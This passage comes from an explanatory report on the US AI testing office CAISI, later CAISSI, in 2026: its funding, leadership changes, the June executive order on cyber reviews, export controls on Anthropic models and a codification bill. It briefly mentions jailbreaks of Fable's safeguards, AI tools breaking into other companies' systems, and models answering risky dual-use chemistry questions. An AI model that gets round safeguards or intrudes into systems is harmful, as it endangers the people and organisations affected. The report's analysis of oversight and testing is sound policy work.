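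SecureWorld wrote that every major American frontier developer now took part, although Meta was not among the five companies it named. The agreements also required less of developers than the article's headline suggests. NIST calls such agreements voluntary, and its announcement mentioned no duty to submit every model, wait for CAISI's results or fix what the testers found, and set no level of danger at which a release would have to stop. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, pointed out that developers could leave the arrangement at any time.

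### What CAISI had to spend

Sam Winter-Levy wrote in July 2025 that CAISI would need adequate resources. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), has since put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, while Sexton put it at $15 million. Sexton's figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), which published a detailed cost estimate for CAISI's tasks on May 13, 2026.

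The two figures differ because only the larger one includes a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, which ran through September 2026. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the government. The loan was spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, adding $5 million a year. The $15 million is therefore the better measure of what CAISI could spend in the period up to May 2026, while the $10 million is the better measure of its regular funding. The appropriation was no larger than the $10 million that AISI had in 2024, before the Action Plan added to the office's work.

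IFP estimated that all of CAISI's tasks would cost up to $84 million a year:

| Work | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government, including joint research and hackathons | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |
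| Leadership, support staff, overhead, contracts and computing (the remainder) | about $32 million |

IFP assumed that a technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other costs. At that rate, CAISI's entire $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

IFP also estimated that a limited version of CAISI would cost $26 million. This version could run basic evaluations, set baseline standards and hold the Action Plan's twice-yearly meetings. It could not join the Pentagon's research program on interpretability and control, help run the hackathon or do much to protect developers' technology from theft. CAISI's actual budget was little more than half that amount.

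The $84 million estimate depends on some debatable choices. IFP used one salary for everyone, which it acknowledged was too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. It consulted AI evaluation organizations, which know the work well but may tend to favor more government spending on it. The estimate also assumes that CAISI should do everything on IFP's list. Michael Kratsios, who helped write the Action Plan, had described a narrower role, which would cost less. Still, $15 million would be enough for the full list only if the estimate were more than five times too high.

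Britain's spending supports the same conclusion. The Associated Press reported that $10 million was about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, which implies a budget of about $80 million, close to IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI. IFP also calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of its government budget. That comparison is less persuasive, because testing a model doesn't cost ten times as much in a country with a bigger government budget.

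The White House requested $27 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2027, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. If Congress agreed, that would have paid for roughly the limited version. The administration could also provide money sooner from NIST's main research account, which held about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of which IFP thought was flexible. CAISI's shortage therefore partly reflected the Commerce Department's own priorities.

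### The director dismissed in April 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as CAISI's director. He was out after four days. SecureWorld reported that Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job.

According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration at the time. The company had told the Pentagon not to use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce Department official thanked Burns and said the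 department had decided to move in a different direction. The official gave no reason for the decision, so the statement doesn't contradict the Post's explanation.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. He had far more experience than Burns in running government science, but much less in building frontier models. The greater harm may have been to recruitment. The Action Plan told agencies to hire leading AI researchers, many of whom have worked at one of a few companies. A researcher at Anthropic considering a job at CAISI would have had good reason to hesitate after April.

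### Mythos and the Rosen and Covino memo

That same month, Anthropic's new model showed why the government needed such people. The company disclosed that Mythos Preview had cyber capabilities it considered too dangerous to release publicly, and gave only about 40 organizations access. IFP described Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a significant jump in AI's ability to carry out large cyberattacks on its own.

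In IFP's view, the government was largely unprepared despite more than a year of warnings. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Mythos, while the National Security Agency was reportedly using it even though the Pentagon had blacklisted its developer. More money for CAISI would have helped the government understand the model sooner, but would not by itself have settled which agencies could use it.

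Brianna Rosen, who had covered the Action Plan for Just Security, set out a response with Christopher Covino in a memo that IAPS published. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, wrote that CAISI lacked the legal authority and resources to match its mission. They wanted the White House to work with Congress to put it into law and give it at least $84 million a year. They also wanted CAISI to:

- test for loss of control, for the ability to automate AI research and for how well safeguards work;
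- write standards for monitoring AI systems after their release in high-stakes settings;
- run joint evaluations and exchange staff with the UK AI Security Institute;
- negotiate agreements to evaluate models that developers use only internally.

Rosen and Covino's budget figure matches IFP's, so it is not separate evidence of what CAISI needs. It may also be too low, because IFP had costed the tasks CAISI already had, and their proposals added more. Loss of control, for instance, goes well beyond the cyber, biological and chemical risks Lutnick had named as examples in 2025.

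The proposal on internal models addresses a problem that neither money nor codification would solve. Developers often use their most capable systems internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. Rosen and Covino thought the existing agreements appeared to cover only models that companies planned to release, so a model like Mythos could be in use inside a company for months before CAISI had any right to see it. But they still wanted these agreements to be voluntary, so a developer with something worrying to hide could decline to sign one.

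## June to December 2026: White House control, a bill in Congress and a second renaming

On May 21, 2026, President Trump called off signing an executive order on frontier models because he thought it might get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed an order on June 2. The administration had reportedly considered making government reviews of new models mandatory but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

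### The executive order of June 2

Trump gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a way of testing models for dangerous cyber capabilities. They had to build a classified benchmark and choose a threshold, and the NSA's director would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". According to Rosen and O'Brien in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a developer can then ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and get help choosing those partners.

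The 30 days come before the first release to outside partners, which may itself come well before the public release. If the order had applied in April and Anthropic had chosen to use it, the government could have had access to Mythos Preview up to a month before the first outside organizations did. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Theo Bearman of IAPS thought agencies would need the full 30 days because outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers gave them.

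Developers do not have to take part. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. The new process differs from CAISI's existing agreements mainly in who runs it and what it covers.

| | CAISI's agreements | June 2 order |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | CAISI, with help from other agencies | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
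| Subject | National security risks, including cyber, biological and chemical ones | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Duty to take part | None | None |
| Results | CAISI published some evaluations | Classified benchmark, with assessments shared "as appropriate" |

The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, about the benchmark and the threshold. CAISI therefore has at best an advisory role in work close to what the Action Plan had asked it to lead. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* called the new process a parallel track for evaluations that CAISI had previously led. Some officials had the same complaint, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After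 3 Months* (2026) noted that the White House also did not include CAISI among the agencies it named when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

Putting the NSA in charge of cyber tests seems reasonable, because it knows more about real attacks than CAISI does. But the order doesn't create a similar process for biological or chemical weapons, or for models that can automate AI research. Bearman wanted the definition of a covered model to include such capabilities. Until the definition does, testing for them fits more naturally under CAISI's own agreements.

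Brianna Rosen, who had recently asked the White House to fund and codify CAISI, still welcomed the order as a step toward a more systematic approach. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation also approved, but wanted Congress to make the protections mandatory. This went further than his 2025 request that Congress give CAISI more resources and authority.

### Geltzer's firm and Phillips-Robins on the new policy

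Just Security contributor Joshua Geltzer is a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, whose client alert, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, described a notable turn toward concern about safety and security. The firm stressed that developers kept control over when to release their models. It advised companies that already had agreements with CAISI to assess how the new framework would affect them, and warned that voluntary practices could later become conditions of government contracts. These are the firm's views, not necessarily Geltzer's. In *Frontier AI and the New AI Executive Order with Josh Geltzer*, an episode of the podcast National Security Law Today, he and the host discussed whether the voluntary process could grow into a stronger legal framework.

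Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2026) argued in *The Next Mythos Moments*, published on the legal website Lawfare, that voluntary cyber reviews should start with CAISI. They credited the argument to Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier. They called CAISI the government's "deepest repository of AI expertise" and its best hope of keeping a cooperative relationship with the leading developers. They worried that if civilian agencies couldn't respond to a dangerous model, intelligence agencies or the military, which prefer secrecy and central control, would take over.

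They also wanted CAISI to hire more people and prepare tests for open-weight models. A developer can keep safeguards on a model it runs itself, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Without tests designed for this problem, officials might simply block such releases. Phillips-Robins's confidence in the office is not surprising, since he had advised Gina Raimondo when her department created AISI. The argument about open-weight models is sound even without that confidence, because CAISI had already tested such models.

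### The order to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the June 2 order. Gizmodo reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

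Some CAISI assessments still appeared. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, a week after the Journal's report, and NIST later posted CAISI's assessment of it. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit with a cutoff of August 27, also lists a preliminary assessment by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities.

Both models are Chinese, so the halt may have covered only American models, or officials may have made exceptions. If it covered only American models, CAISI would tell the public about the weaknesses of Chinese systems but not those of the systems most Americans use. Officials have a good reason to keep some findings secret, since a detailed account of how a model helps an attacker could help other attackers. But CAISI could leave out the details and still publish its overall conclusions.

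Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on June 30. In a letter published in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd supported the NSA's role and wanted the two organizations to work together. He argued that published tests help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In a November report carried by ABC News, the Associated Press dated Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, but Budd's letter shows that at least one senator had asked earlier. The AP also said the center had stopped publishing its research, which is too broad given the two assessments of Chinese models.

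The administration was even more guarded about the new testing framework. On August 3, a White House official said the framework was final but did not explain what the tests would measure or how agencies would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The White House had still not published the framework as of September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

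### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Less than two weeks after Trump ruled out mandatory preclearance, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security. The controls limited access for people who were not American. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers worldwide, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. The administration also held up the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 over similar fears. Officials lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June.

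The trouble began when some of Anthropic's partners reported ways to get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). CAISI played only a peripheral role in the decisions on either company's models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was briefed on the technical capabilities of Anthropic's model and that his office seemed to have tested it days before it went offline. Fall then held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

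Anthropic claimed that many openly available models shared the weakness. CAISI could have checked this by trying a jailbreak on several models, as it had in its first DeepSeek evaluation. This would have shown whether Fable was unusually easy to misuse, but not whether its greater capabilities justified stricter treatment.

Transformer also pointed out that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that stayed confidential. It also had less than a third of the UK institute's staff.

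In July 2025, critics worried that nobody could delay the release of a dangerous model. The episode showed that the Commerce Department had a way to do so, through powers unrelated to CAISI. CAISI, the department's own testing office, had little influence on the decision. More money might have made its tests faster or more thorough, but officials could still have ignored them.

### Fall's resignation and the bill to codify CAISI

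Fall resigned on July 20, three months after taking over from Collin Burns. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on June 30, became CAISI's acting director. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks, and an official said Fall's appointment was always intended to be temporary. But CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

Congress had made more progress by then on the legal basis that Sam Winter-Levy had called for in Just Security. On June 25 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Its main provisions would:

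- establish the office in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation;
- authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032;
- allow it to hire a limited number of "critical technical experts";
- require a study of whether it should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority and money.

The $20 million would be double the 2026 appropriation but less than the $27 million the White House had requested for 2027. Obernolte called the amount insufficient. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that he proposed $100 million a year and an end to the cap on experts, then withdrew both amendments. Transformer explained that a procedural rule prevented the committee from exceeding $20 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a larger sum and promised to work on it later.

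The bill would protect the office by writing it into law, but developers could still refuse to submit their models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that the money would let CAISI do much the same work "a little bit better". Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had drafted a broader bill that would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license private auditors. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Most Democrats thought the draft would override too many state AI laws, which left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

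After the committee's vote, the narrower bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. In July, Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought a major AI bill was unlikely to pass in 2026. They wanted the administration to strengthen CAISI without waiting for one.

### The second renaming

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order Trump signed on September 29, directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". CAISI then took its current name, CAISSI.

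The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. A definition matters because AI developers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, whereas the order applies the term to AI in general. Some agencies were still using "AI" in early December, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

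CAISSI's mission text is otherwise almost the same as CAISI's in June 2025, including the six duties and the focus on "demonstrable risks". Unlike the first renaming, which came with real changes in the office's priorities, this one changed little besides the name.

The new text also leaves out what had changed since June, with no mention of the classified benchmark, covered frontier models or any limit on publishing. A reader of NIST's page could easily conclude that CAISSI still had the position CAISI held a year earlier.

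The office continued its technical work under the new name. On October 28, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the office. The questions are "dual-use", meaning their answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model got roughly 67% right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

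The models' judgment was more worrying than their knowledge, because they usually answered questions even when they recognized them as potentially dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but didn't find them. The scores don't measure how much a model would help a novice make a weapon, which would require comparing novices with and without the model. DualChem is also only partial evidence of how well CAISSI is functioning, since the partnership dates from February 2025, before the first renaming, and Scale published the results.

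### Informal reporting to the White House

On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to an unnamed White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers.

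Critics feared that the White House would politicize decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might change or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The report gave no example of an altered finding. But the White House had already removed one director and stopped some of the office's publications before the new arrangement began.

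Others told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The export-control episode supports this argument somewhat, because people with access to Trump settled it, and CAISI's place inside the Commerce Department had brought it little influence. But an informal arrangement depends heavily on who works in the White House. Wiles, who had coordinated AI policy across the departments for eight months, has since left as chief of staff. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* described an effort to fill the gap after staff upheavals.
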